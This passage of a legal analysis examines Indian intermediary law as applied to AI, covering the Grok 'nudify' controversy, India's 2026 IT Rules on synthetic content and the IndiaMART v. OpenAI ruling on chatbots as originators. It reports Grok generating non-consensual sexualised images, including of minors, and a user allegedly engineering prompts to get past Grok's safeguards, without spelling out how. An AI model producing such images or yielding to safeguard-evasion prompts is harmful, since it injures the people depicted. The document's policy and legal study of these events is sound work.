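The user who asks for the picture has no safe harbour. If the request is a public post, X is an ordinary intermediary for that post. Suspending the user's account stops him, at least until he opens another, but other people can still make the same request.

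Safe harbour fits worst where the model makes the picture. The Supreme Court Observer notes that users add prompts, but the company controls the training data, internal settings and filters that shape the output. xAI's best answer is that the user chose the photograph and dictated the change, so Grok resembles photo-editing software. This argument is better than the one a chatbot company would have after its system volunteered a falsehood about Dr Rao, because here the user wanted the result. But it does more to blame the user than to bring xAI within section 79, because Grok modified a photograph, which the section's neutrality condition does not allow. Removal achieves little at this stage, since the model can make the same picture again. For sexualised images of children, the offence may be complete before anyone posts anything, because section 67B of the IT Act punishes creating them.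 Sections 67 and 67A, on obscene and sexually explicit material, punish publishing or transmitting it.

Grok's account then published the picture, which most chatbots leave to the user. Whoever runs the account can hardly claim to be an intermediary for the post, any more than a newspaper could for its own article. xAI might argue that the user caused the post by asking in public. Deleting the post helps because it ends the publication, although other people may have saved copies.

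Parliament wrote section 79 for activity like X's display of the post, and takedown does the most good at this stage because much of the injury comes from strangers seeing the picture. Whether X can use the exemption depends partly on company structure. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, a platform may remain an intermediary if an independent firm develops and runs the AI tool, and that firm is then directly liable as the originator. X and xAI are legally separate but under common control. If a court looked past that separation, it would find that X was hosting its own material, which section 79 does not cover. Otherwise, the court would probably protect X as long as X removed pictures on notice, unless it held that X had "aided" the unlawful act by building Grok into the service.

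### What changed Grok's output

Blocking 3,500 posts did not stop Grok from making more such images. The first restriction on generation came on 9 January, when Grok told users that only paying subscribers could use its image tools, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy Is Another Example of the Need* (2026). This reduced the number of people who could request images, but subscribers could still get the same pictures.

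On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer "edit images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", according to Tech Policy Press' *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok Undressing Controversy*. This was the first announced measure aimed at the output itself. ThePrint reports that X said its block on generating such images applied in jurisdictions where they are illegal, which suggests the company was responding to the underlying laws on sexual images.

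The change to Grok is hard to attribute to India's threat. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, had been pressing X and xAI about their legal duties. Andrews reports in *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK speeds up sexual deepfake ban* that X changed Grok shortly after California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. India's notices are more likely to have prompted the takedowns, since X reported those to MeitY. But India asked early and precisely for safeguards on generation, and its refusal to accept takedowns as an answer probably added to the pressure.

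The restrictions also failed to stop all sexual deepfakes. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Wired found dozens of non-consensual ones on Grok.com, depicting celebrities and an American politician, and that guides to evading the limits were circulating openly. A notice about posts on X would not have removed those images.

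### The European investigation

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of deploying Grok's functions in the EU, according to its press release, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act* reports that one issue is whether X produced a risk assessment for Grok before rolling it out. The Commission also extended an older investigation into X's recommendation algorithms.

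This approach avoids the question, raised in India, of who originated a picture. X's duty to assess risk covers the design of its service, so the Commission can examine the decision to build Grok into the service without first deciding whether X is exempt from liability for any particular image.

X's own reports give the Commission useful evidence. Vergnolle read the three annual risk reports X had published and found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. X could answer that a separate company runs the chatbot, and the Commission will have to decide how far a platform may define what belongs to its own service.

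By 3 December 2026, more than ten months after opening the case, the Commission had not announced an outcome. (Its €120 million fine on X in late 2025 belongs to a separate case, in which it accepted X's remedies in July 2026.) An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the week of 3 December, but Vergnolle doubts whether new prohibitions help much if regulators do not enforce the old ones.

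### American lawsuits and Minnesota's ban

The woman from South Carolina sued on 23 January in federal court in California. Her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) names two xAI companies, but not X, as defendants and calls Grok xAI's "product". In late September the judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The ruling did not decide whether xAI is liable.

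Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued separately in New York and argued that Grok's output is xAI's own creation, aiming to keep the company from using Section 230. xAI replied partly that St. Clair had accepted its terms of service by asking Grok to delete the images, according to *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*. If courts accept this, a victim who tries the quickest route to removal may give up her choice of court.

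xAI has also tried to place responsibility on users. In July it sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had engineered prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards and make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes it as apparently the first case by an AI company against a user over its own system's output. A user can certainly be guilty without the developer being innocent, and a claim before the High Court in London is testing whether xAI answers for what its users make.

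From 1 August 2026, Minnesota banned apps and websites that let users generate non-consensual sexualised images, with fines of up to $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). xAI challenged the law days before it took effect. *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that on 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and called the state's choice to prohibit the tool "a direct response to the unique harms" of the technology. xAI gave notice of an appeal. Grok had already changed in Minnesota by the time of the ruling, according to *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026). This is clearer evidence of cause and effect than anything from January, because the change was specific to one state and xAI had told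 the court that it would suspend features there for fear of fines.

### Reaching a developer without a platform

MeitY could write to X about Grok's internal workings because Musk controls both X and xAI, which develops Grok. X needed safe harbour for its users' posts, and xAI could change the model. Threatening X's safe harbour could therefore lead xAI to change Grok, even though section 79 probably never protected the images Grok generated.

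Common control made this easier but was not necessary. If X had licensed a chatbot from an unrelated developer, it could have disconnected the chatbot's account or demanded new filters before renewing the contract. The developer would have had a commercial reason to comply, though only for the version on X.

Threatening X's safe harbour helps little when the images are made and shared outside X, as in a case from Tennessee. Three plaintiffs, two of them minors, allege that a man used a third-party app that licensed Grok to digitally undress them in photographs, and that the images then circulated on Discord and Telegram, according to Particle.news' *Tennessee Plaintiffs File Class Action Accusing xAI’s Grok*. X had no part in this. Had it happened in India, MeitY could have sent removal notices to Discord and Telegram, but the company whose servers allegedly generated the images would have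 had no hosting immunity to lose.

India would have to prosecute such a developer for the offences themselves or block its service. Prosecutors would need to show that the company falls under provisions written for people who publish or create obscene material. Blocking is quicker, but section 69A of the IT Act, the main blocking power, covers grounds such as national security and public order and does not mention obscenity. Minnesota's law applies to whoever offers the tool, whether or not they own a platform or claim an immunity.

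## India's 2026 rules on AI-generated content

On 10 February 2026, less than six weeks after its first notice to X about Grok, MeitY amended the IT Rules to cover realistic synthetic pictures, video and sound. Unlike the ministry's advisories, the amendment is binding law. MeitY made it under section 87 of the IT Act and published it in the official gazette as the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026). Like Minnesota's ban, it tries to stop people from making certain content at all, but it applies only to intermediaries.

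### From draft to gazette

MeitY released a draft on 22 October 2025 and asked for comments by 6 November, according to Storyboard18's *MeitY releases draft IT Rules; targets deepfakes, synthetic content* (2025). It then relaxed several provisions. It narrowed the definition, which could have covered AI-written text, to sound and images. It also dropped the requirement that a label fill at least 10% of the content, and the final rules require only that the label be prominent. MeitY also excluded routine editing, according to the law firm comparisons in CMS INDUSLAW's *AI And Accountability* (2026) and Nishith Desai Associates' *AI-Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026).

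In other respects the final rules are stricter than the draft. The draft's duties on AI tools applied to services for creating or altering synthetic content, and MeitY extended them to services for sharing it. Nishith Desai Associates expect this to bring in messaging apps and cloud storage. The final rules also cut the deadline for obeying government removal notices from 36 hours to three. The draft had left that deadline unchanged, according to an Internet Freedom Foundation statement printed in NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection* (2026), so the public consultation apparently never covered the change.

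The rules came into force on 20 February, which gave companies ten days to prepare. MediaNama (2026), a technology policy site, has filed a freedom-of-information request asking whether MeitY told platforms to prepare for labelling before it published the final text.

MeitY issued answers to frequently asked questions (FAQs) the day after it notified the rules, according to India TV's *Good faith AI use exempt as India tightens synthetic content rules* (2026). MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a condensed copy of the FAQs, includes a warning that they are not a legal document. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published on 26 February, corrected two clauses in the gazette text that cited the code of criminal procedure instead of the penal code.

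### What counts as synthetic

Rule 2(1)(wa) defines synthetically generated information as sound or images artificially or algorithmically created or altered with a computer. The material must appear "real, authentic or true" and depict a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to find "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event". A cloned voice or a faked video of a riot qualifies, but a cartoon of a politician does not. The definition does not mention AI, and Khaitan & Co's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* describes it as technology-neutral, so a convincing fake made by hand in photo-editing software would also qualify.

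The rules exclude three kinds of work:

- routine or good-faith editing that does not materially change the meaning, such as stabilising a shaky video or removing background noise, to take two of the FAQ examples that ThePrint reports;
- good-faith preparation of documents, presentations, training materials and research, unless it produces a false document or false electronic record;
- the use of software solely for purposes such as translation, accessibility or searchability, without altering any material part of the original.

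A platform that sees only the finished file will often struggle to apply these exclusions, because judging good faith requires knowing the maker's purpose, and judging material alteration requires knowing what the original looked like. Satire is also hard to classify. Nishith Desai Associates thinks clear parody may fall outside the definition but considers re-enactments and embellished content a grey area. CMS INDUSLAW would have preferred categories based on intent and likely harm, since the same definition covers both a realistic advertisement and a fraudulent video.

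### Whether the rules cover text

Law firms disagree about whether the rules cover text-only content. Khaitan & Co list it as excluded, while Mondaq's *Decoding the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code)* points out that only the FAQs explicitly exclude it. JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026) suggests that the rules may cover text that creates a false document or record. This reading has some support, because the rules' list of prohibited content includes false documents.

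The gazette text nevertheless supports the exclusion. Synthetically generated information must be "audio, visual or audio-visual information", which rule 2(1)(ca) defines with a list of sounds, images, graphics, videos and similar content that does not include text. If words on a screen counted as "visual information" because they are visible, the definition would cover nearly every electronic record and the limit would be pointless. The clause on false documents does not support JSA's reading either, because it prohibits only "such synthetically generated information" as results in a false document, so content must meet the definition before the clause can apply.

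The same reasoning casts doubt on one of MeitY's own examples. According to Nishith Desai Associates, the ministry's guidance treats forged certificates and fake official letters as unlawful synthetic information. A picture of a forged letter is visual, but it does not obviously depict a person or an event, whereas a fake identity card with a photograph depicts a person.

The new rules therefore do not require a chatbot company to label or filter its written answers or embed metadata in them. This matters most for dangerous instructions. The prohibited list includes content about "the preparation, development or procurement of explosive material, arms or ammunition". That covers a realistic synthetic video of a man assembling a bomb but not a chatbot's written instructions, which could be just as useful to a bomber. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* notes that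 intermediaries' existing duties still apply to unlawful text. Those duties are mostly to warn users and remove material on notice.

When a chatbot also produces images or speech, the definition can cover those outputs. Speech is harder to classify. MeitY's examples include cloning a real person's voice, but the words "any individual" could also cover an invented speaker who sounds human. CMS INDUSLAW thinks the definition may cover a fraudulent deepfake of an imaginary economist. If so, an ordinary voice assistant with a lifelike voice might need a spoken disclosure before it answers.

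### Services that make or share synthetic content

The main duties are in rule 3(3), which applies to an intermediary that "offers a computer resource which may enable, permit, or facilitate" the making or sharing of synthetic content. The intermediary must take "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to prevent users from making or sharing unlawful synthetic content. The rule lists sexual content, including child abuse material and intimate images shared without consent; false documents; content about explosives; and deceptive depictions of real people or events.

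The sexual category also includes "vulgar" and "indecent" material. It is unclear whether the named categories only give examples of what is already illegal or add to it. If they add to it, MeitY has prohibited some pictures that Parliament never prohibited. The narrower reading, that they are only examples, is safer because a ministry cannot create an offence through a rule about due diligence.

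The prevention duty requires reasonable steps, so a service does not breach it merely because one user gets past a filter. CMS INDUSLAW suggests screening prompts, checking outputs, logging repeated attempts and tuning the model to resist manipulation. It warns that revised terms of service and keyword blocking may not be enough. A service that licenses its model from a developer would have to secure these safeguards by contract.

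Labelling is stricter because the service must "ensure" that all lawful synthetic content carries a prominent visible label or, for audio, a spoken notice at the start. It must also embed permanent metadata or a similar marker, "to the extent technically feasible", with a unique identifier for the tool that made the content. The 2024 advisory also called for metadata that identified the user. The service may not help anyone remove the label or metadata, and the FAQs rule out a "remove watermark" button.

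Suitable techniques exist. OpenAI attaches cryptographically signed records to ChatGPT's images under the C2PA industry standard, and Google DeepMind's SynthID puts an invisible watermark in the content itself. CMS INDUSLAW cautions that these techniques are not foolproof and that users may strip metadata with other software.

The service must warn its users that making unlawful synthetic content can lead to prosecution, suspension and, where the law allows, disclosure of their identity to the victim. Under rule 3(1)(cb), it must also act quickly once it learns of a breach. *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, the government portal Vikaspedia's digest of the FAQs, describes this as a duty to act against unlawful content. But the gazette text refers to content under sub-clause (ii), which is the *lawful* content that needs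 a label. Read literally, the clause requires the service to act on an unlabelled holiday picture but not on a malicious deepfake. This is probably a drafting mistake, though MeitY did not change it when it corrected the rules.

### Large social media platforms

A social media service with more than five million Indian users must ask users whether a post is synthetic before it appears. The service must then check the answer by technical means and label the post if either the user or the check confirms that it is synthetic. CMS INDUSLAW suggests letting users answer "I am not sure" and checking those posts more closely.

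Platforms will find it hard to check whether content is synthetic, because missing metadata does not prove that a picture is genuine, and detection software both misses synthetic content and flags genuine content. The rule requires "reasonable and proportionate" measures, but the same sentence requires platforms to ensure that no synthetic content appears without a declaration or label. A platform that "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" content that breaks the rules is treated as having failed in its due diligence. Nishith Desai Associates find it unclear what counts as knowledge here, or whether a platform could lose its safe harbour over an honest failure to detect something. They expect cautious platforms to label so much content that users stop noticing the labels.

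MeitY also changed the wording of rule 4(4), which previously required large platforms to "endeavour to deploy" automated tools to find sexual violence, child abuse and exact copies of material that the platform has already removed under rule 3(1)(d). Large platforms must now deploy these tools, a change that has proved more contentious than the new labels.

### Deadlines for every intermediary

The amendment also shortened the deadlines for all intermediaries, and these apply to ordinary posts as well as synthetic ones.

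| Event | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Court order or government notice to remove content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity, sexual content or impersonation, including morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Request to remove most other content that rule 3(1)(b) prohibits | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Other complaints | 15 days | 7 days |
| Reminder to users of the rules and penalties | Every year | Every three months |

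A service must remove content within three hours of receiving a valid notice. The official who sends the notice needs written authorisation. If a police officer sends it, they must hold at least the rank of Deputy Inspector General.

These deadlines were not new in August 2026, though some newspapers reported them then as a fresh proposal. The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) called them draft rules. But the official statement behind the reports described what intermediaries "are now required" to do, according to IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026), and the deadlines match those in the February gazette.

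### Removing content without losing safe harbour

In rule 2(1B), MeitY repeated its assurance from the 2021 rules that an intermediary does not breach section 79's neutrality condition by removing or blocking content to comply with the rules. Without that assurance, filtering users' posts might otherwise seem to be a breach. The new clause expressly includes violations that the intermediary itself finds with automated tools.

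The clause protects only removal and blocking. It does not mention adding labels and metadata to files, which the amendment also requires and which is closer to modifying information than deletion is. A court would be unlikely to penalise a company for doing what a rule required, but MeitY could easily have removed the doubt. The clause also does not protect a company whose model generated a picture, because generating content is not removing or blocking it.

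### Three services under the rules

Suppose the company behind a website that generates pictures from users' descriptions is an intermediary. The site needs reasonable filters against requests such as a photograph of a real minister taking a bribe that never happened. It may generate a realistic crowd in an imaginary Delhi market for a brochure, but it must label the picture and embed the metadata, and it could not sell subscribers a version without the label. A watercolour of the same market needs no label, since nobody would mistake it for a real event. If the site stores users' pictures and a woman complains that one shows her naked, it has two hours to remove it. The declaration rule for large platforms probably does not apply, because people do not visit the site mainly to interact with one another.

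All of this depends on the company being an intermediary for pictures its own model makes. If a court decides that it is not, rule 3(3) does not apply to those pictures, although the criminal law still does.

A company that offers a text chatbot has far fewer duties. If the chatbot writes the false accusation about Dr Rao, the company has no duty under rule 3(3) to prevent or label the answer. Assuming the company is an intermediary, it must still send its users the quarterly reminder and delete a stored answer within three hours of a court order. If a user instead asks the chatbot for a recording of Dr Rao confessing in her cloned voice, rule 3(3) applies because the recording is audio and portrays a real person.

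An open-weight image model running on a laptop is almost entirely outside the rules. The IT Act's definition of "computer resource" includes software, so the model arguably fits that part of rule 3(3). But the developer is not an intermediary for pictures it never receives, stores or transmits. It cannot filter the user's prompts, and the user can delete any code that adds a label without breaking the rule against removing labels, which binds intermediaries and not users. The website where the user downloaded the model is an intermediary for that file, and MeitY might argue that the site "facilitates" the creation of synthetic content. The site could take the file down, but the copy on the laptop would still work.

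The rules first have a practical effect when the laptop's owner posts the picture on a large social network, which must ask whether the picture is synthetic. An owner who intends to deceive will answer no. If the picture has no metadata, the network must rely on detection software or on someone recognising the fake.

### Duties on making, a penalty for hosting

The rules regulate how content is made, but a company that breaks them loses an exemption for content made by others. MeitY's wording partly reconciles the two. The warning that services must give refers to a user "directing, instructing or otherwise causing" the intermediary's computer resource to create content. This treats the user as the maker and the company as a service provider, rather like a photo lab. That description is reasonable for a picture made to a user's detailed order, but it fits poorly when the model adds something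 harmful that nobody requested.

However, MeitY's rules cannot make a company an intermediary if the Act does not. The Calcutta High Court provisionally treated ChatGPT as an originator. If courts treat image generators the same way, rule 3(3) would not bind the generators for the pictures they produce. It could still bind a cloud storage firm that merely holds those pictures, so the companies best able to prevent the harm would have the weakest duties under the rules.

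Loss of immunity is an especially poor sanction for breaching the labelling duty, because that duty applies only to *lawful* synthetic content. If a service fails to label a harmless picture of a market, nobody has a claim against it over the picture, so losing immunity for that picture has no effect. The sanction is a serious threat only if one missing label removes the company's protection for everything its users post. That would be grossly disproportionate and hard to square with a statute that defines an intermediary record by record. The amendment sets no fine as an intermediate penalty. A social network with millions of posts may comply anyway rather than test whether it would lose all its protection, but a stand-alone image generator that hosts little has much less reason to worry.

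### Whether MeitY exceeded its powers

There is a serious argument that parts of the amendment go beyond the IT Act. The powers MeitY cited concern the procedure for blocking content under section 69A and guidelines for intermediaries under section 79. Neither section mentions preventing people from creating content. Section 79(3)(b) also applies only after a court order or government notice, whereas rule 3(3) requires a service, before any order, to decide for itself whether what a user wants to make would be unlawful. The objection Kakkar and colleagues raised against the 2022 proposal applies here too, since a rule cannot take back an exemption the Act gives.

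The government can answer that due diligence is a separate condition of safe harbour and that Parliament left the executive to define it. It can also argue that the rule requires reasonable measures, not perfect results, and that a company offering a tool should take care over how people use it. These arguments are fairly strong for labelling, which requires a service to describe content without judging its legality. They are plausible for child abuse images, which are illegal whatever the context. They are weakest for defamation, forgery or "indecent" pictures, where filtering requires judgements that courts find difficult.

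### Free speech and the cases in court

The Internet Freedom Foundation argues that the short deadlines turn intermediaries into "rapid fire censors". Newsreel Asia's *From the Editor's Desk* adds that whether a post is illegal in India often depends on context, such as satire or local meaning, so a three-hour limit encourages companies to remove doubtful posts before users can object.

According to *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026), officials reply that 36 hours was too long once content had gone viral. This is persuasive for intimate images, which can do most of their damage within hours, but much less persuasive for a disputed political joke. MeitY's FAQs also present the assurance in rule 2(1B) as encouraging companies to act early without fear of losing safe harbour. That addresses the companies' worry but not the speakers', because it makes excessive removal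 less risky for the companies. Business has been more welcoming. *Trust, Traceability, and Transparency* (2026), from the American chamber of commerce AMCHAM India, called the amendments "commendable" and close to principles its members already supported.

Early evidence of over-removal comes from the automated searches under rule 4(4). *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, compared with 41,357 in the previous six months. Meta attributes the rise to automated detection of identical copies rather than to more government orders. The total alone does not show that Meta removed lawful speech, since a million copies of one illegal video would count as a million items. Stronger evidence comes from the posts Meta blocked in India between 29 September and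 23 November 2026, which included birthday greetings and wedding invitations featuring the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi. Either Meta's software went beyond what the rule requires and matched posts that were not exact copies, or officials had previously ordered the removal of identical harmless posts.

Two petitions in the Delhi High Court challenge rule 4(4). In one, the legal news site LiveLaw (2026) asks the court to restore two Instagram reels about Supreme Court proceedings. The court issued notice to the other side on 19 November. Manu Jain, an official of the opposition Congress party's youth wing, filed the other petition on 25 November over the Gandhi posts. Meta opposed it on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case to 18 January 2027. Sinha notes that the Supreme Court upheld section 69A partly because it limits the grounds for blocking and gives affected speakers a chance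 to be heard. Removals under the IT Rules lack those safeguards, and automated matching repeats each removal across a platform.

Another ruling may help the petitioners. In October 2026 a High Court held that natural justice requires telling users about takedown orders that affect them, although the rules do not require it (Hindustan Times, *In spotlight after HC ruling*, 2026). Petitions in Bombay by the comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani concern an earlier amendment on takedown notices, and the court adjourned them indefinitely in September (Benwal, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*, 2026). The Delhi petitions target automated blocking, so even if they succeed, the court could leave the duties on generation tools in force.

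## IndiaMART v. OpenAI: is ChatGPT an intermediary or an originator?

A company whose model generates pictures or speech must follow the 2026 rules only if it is an intermediary for that output. The Calcutta High Court was one of the first Indian courts to consider whether a chatbot company is an intermediary, in a commercial dispute over links missing from ChatGPT's answers. In May 2026 the court provisionally classed ChatGPT as an originator, but the parties settled before trial.

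### The missing links

IndiaMART has run an online business-to-business marketplace since 1996 and relies heavily on visitors from search. It sued OpenAI in December 2025 because ChatGPT's search answers left out links to its listings. Users who asked for a product sold on IndiaMART got a link to the seller's own website instead, according to JSA's *ChatGPT is not an Intermediary says Calcutta High Court* (2026). OpenAI explained that IndiaMART was on the US Trade Representative's 2024 list of "notorious markets", which is associated with intellectual property violations. IndiaMART answered that the list has no legal force in India and that ChatGPT still linked to DHgate, Pinduoduo, Shopee and Taobao, which were on the same list.

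Justice Ravi Krishan Kapur heard the case on 24 December, when OpenAI had no lawyer in court. The judge found a "strong prima facie case" of selective discrimination, which means the claim looked strong on a first examination. But Kapur did not order OpenAI to restore the links, because that would have virtually given IndiaMART final judgment before OpenAI had been heard (Das, 2025, *'Strong Prima Facie Case': Calcutta High Court Flags Unfair Exclusion Of IndiaMART*).

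### Why OpenAI did not want to be an intermediary

Companies usually claim to be intermediaries because they want safe harbour. In this case the claimant, IndiaMART, said that OpenAI was an intermediary, and OpenAI denied it. IndiaMART wanted OpenAI to be bound by an intermediary's duties, especially the duty to respect citizens' constitutional rights under rule 3(1)(n) of the IT Rules. It argued that this rule forbids ChatGPT to discriminate between websites, according to SCC Online. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT's responses made it an originator, according to BananaIP's *No Right to Be Seen*. Originators have no duties under rule 3.

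OpenAI's argument suited this case but could hurt the company in a later one. If someone like Dr Rao sued over a false answer, OpenAI would rather be treated as an intermediary, and her lawyer would quote what it had told the Calcutta court. Judges decide questions of law for themselves, so OpenAI might not be bound by its earlier position, but it would have to explain why it had changed it.

### The order of 20 May

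After hearing both sides, Kapur refused to order OpenAI to show the links while the suit continued. No contract, statute or constitutional provision obliged OpenAI to promote another company's business, and IndiaMART's loss was purely economic. Kapur treated OpenAI's reliance on the American list as an internal business decision that the court could not review in these proceedings. The disparagement claim failed because leaving out a link publishes nothing. According to JSA, the judge also found the complaint somewhat ironic, since IndiaMART had earlier blocked ChatGPT from crawling its website.

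Kapur began by distinguishing a search engine from a language model. A search engine crawls the web and, like a directory, lists pages that may hold the answer, while a language model uses what it has learned to write a direct reply. ChatGPT therefore "acts as a generator of electronic records" and is "not a passive conduit". LiveLaw's *No 'Right To Visibility' Exists On Private AI Platforms* (2026) quotes a more guarded passage, in which Kapur wrote that ChatGPT creates content "or at least in part is instrumental for developing content". The judge concluded that these generative qualities made ChatGPT prima facie an originator.

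Kapur added that IndiaMART would have lost even if ChatGPT were an intermediary. To show a breach of the IT Act, IndiaMART had to prove that the content violated some legal right it held "outside the IT Rules", which it had not done. An intermediary that neglects its due diligence may lose its safe harbour, but as BananaIP explains, this does not give a competitor or customer a right to sue. This part of Kapur's reasoning is sound, because section 79 is only a defence. IndiaMART therefore had little to gain from proving that ChatGPT was an intermediary.

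### How much weight the originator view carries

Kapur called the question of whether ChatGPT is an intermediary or an originator "complicated and vexed", a matter of both law and fact, and left it for trial with technical and expert evidence. Some reports nevertheless presented the originator view as settled. JSA's headline does so, although the text below it describes the order as "an early judicial signal" and not a definitive statement of law. Sourav's *ChatGPT Is ‘Originator’, Not ‘Intermediary’ Under IT Act* says the court "has held" that ChatGPT ought to be treated as an originator. SCC Online goes further and reports the court as stating flatly that OpenAI is not an intermediary and so has no obligation under rule 3(1)(n), but that passage closely follows OpenAI's own argument, as BananaIP lists it.

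The originator view was also unnecessary to the result, since IndiaMART would have lost either way. Another court could follow the decision on visibility and ignore what Kapur wrote about originators. The view also calls for caution because it was only prima facie. Kapur saw a strong prima facie case for IndiaMART in December but none in May, after hearing OpenAI, and the view about originators could have changed just as much after engineers gave evidence.

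The court will probably never hear that evidence in this case. IndiaMART appealed, but on 17 November 2026 its lawyer told a two-judge bench that the parties had settled out of court. Justice Basak's brief order in *Indiamart Inter Mesh Limited vs Open Ai Inc. And Ors* (2026) dismissed the appeal as "not pressed" and neither approved nor rejected the originator view. The order does not mention the original suit, but if the settlement covers the whole dispute, there is nothing left to try.

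India's other prominent case against OpenAI is unlikely to fill the gap, because none of the issues framed in it concerns intermediary status. The news agency ANI sued in the Delhi High Court over the use of its reporting to train ChatGPT. Justice Amit Bansal framed four issues, on jurisdiction, copyright in training, copyright in output and fair dealing (RawLaw, *ANI Media sought to stop OpenAI from training ChatGPT on its copyrighted*). He refused an interim injunction in July 2026, and in September the court asked OpenAI to respond to ANI's appeal (Srivastava, 2026, *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT*).

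### The prompt and the answer

Kapur acknowledged a competing argument that the user supplies the prompt and the intent, while OpenAI supplies only a resource. Mohapatra's commentary on the ruling, *Generative AI*, sets out the reasoning that ChatGPT writes nothing until someone asks, so the user is the originator and OpenAI provides the tool.

The wording of the Act gives this argument some support, since a person who causes a message to be generated can be its originator, and a user who types a prompt causes an answer to be generated. But the words "to any other person" are a problem, as they were for Bina's question about Dr Rao, because the answer comes back to the user. OpenAI's lawyer could reply that those words qualify only "transmitted", so causing a message to be generated is enough. The grammar allows this reading, though it fits poorly with a definition that is mostly about sending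 messages to people.

Even if this argument succeeds, it does not make OpenAI an intermediary. The definition does not limit a message to one originator, so the user and OpenAI may both qualify, the user for causing the answer and OpenAI for generating it. Kapur's description of ChatGPT as instrumental "at least in part" is compatible with this. To be an intermediary, OpenAI would still have to show that it was acting on the user's behalf when it composed the answer.

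The user is sometimes plainly the originator of what a chatbot writes. A chatbot can be compared to a professional letter-writer who works for people who cannot write. If a client dictates a letter, the letter is the client's, and it is still the client's if he only says "ask my brother for money" and leaves the phrasing to the writer. But if the client asks whether a certain doctor is honest, the reply is the writer's own statement, even though the client asked and paid for it. A chatbot resembles the writer taking instructions when it translates a contract or tidies up an email, but it is closer to the writer giving an opinion when it answers a question of fact.

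The comparison with a letter-writer is imperfect because he knows what he is writing, while a company does not read its chatbot's answers. That may matter for fault, particularly in a criminal case, but it does not make the answer the user's words. If two companies' chatbots receive the same question and only one accuses the doctor of a crime, the prompt cannot explain the difference.

The prompt argument was especially weak on IndiaMART's facts, because users did not originate the policy at issue. They allegedly asked for IndiaMART's listings, and ChatGPT withheld them under a policy that OpenAI had chosen.

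### A circle in the definitions

The Act's definition of originator "does not include an intermediary", so a court cannot conclude that OpenAI is an originator until it has decided that OpenAI is not an intermediary. Kapur mostly reasoned in the opposite order, that ChatGPT is an originator because it generates content, and is therefore not an intermediary. This assumes what the court had to decide, because a company that generated a record on someone else's behalf might be an intermediary and therefore not an originator.

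It would be better to start with section 2(1)(w) and ask whether OpenAI received, stored or transmitted the particular answer on behalf of another person and, if not, whether composing it counts as providing a "service with respect to that record". OpenAI's best argument for being an intermediary rests on that last phrase. But a very broad reading of it would also cover a newspaper that prints an article at a reader's request, and would leave almost no originators. A court would probably require the record, or at least its substance, to come from someone else. On that approach, Kapur's conclusion about ChatGPT is right for most answers, but the reasoning behind it needs correcting.

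Kapur's remark that ChatGPT is an "active participant" could matter even if ChatGPT is an intermediary. According to the Supreme Court Observer, the Delhi High Court had already distinguished passive intermediaries from active ones in *MySpace v. Super Cassettes* (2016) and *Christian Louboutin v. Nakul Bajaj* (2018). Under those rulings, an intermediary could lose its immunity by playing an active role. Section 79 makes passivity a condition of safe harbour, but the definition of an intermediary does not mention it. If a court found that ChatGPT was an active intermediary, OpenAI would have to follow the IT Rules without safe-harbour protection, the worst outcome for the company.

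### Links, summaries and quotations

IndiaMART complained about links, the part of ChatGPT's output most like a search engine's. The Act names search engines as intermediaries, and section 79 covers a "communication link". Kapur thought ChatGPT's functions went "much beyond" those of a search engine. That is true of the service as a whole, but less obviously of a list of suppliers with their web addresses. Since the Act applies to each record separately, a court could treat parts of one reply differently. OpenAI would have a fair claim to be an intermediary for the linked pages, but if ChatGPT added that the first supplier was the most reliable, OpenAI would be the originator of that remark.

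Summaries are harder to classify. Suppose a newspaper wrongly reports that Dr Rao lost her licence, and ChatGPT summarises the article accurately and links to it. The accusation came from the newspaper, but the wording is new. A judge might ask whether the summary changed the meaning of the source, which would reward companies for faithful summaries and clear attribution. But the Act refers to records, not claims or ideas, and the summary is a different record from the article. Under the Act's current wording, even an accurate summary is probably OpenAI's own record, and OpenAI would have to rely on the defences that defamation law gives to anyone who repeats a report.

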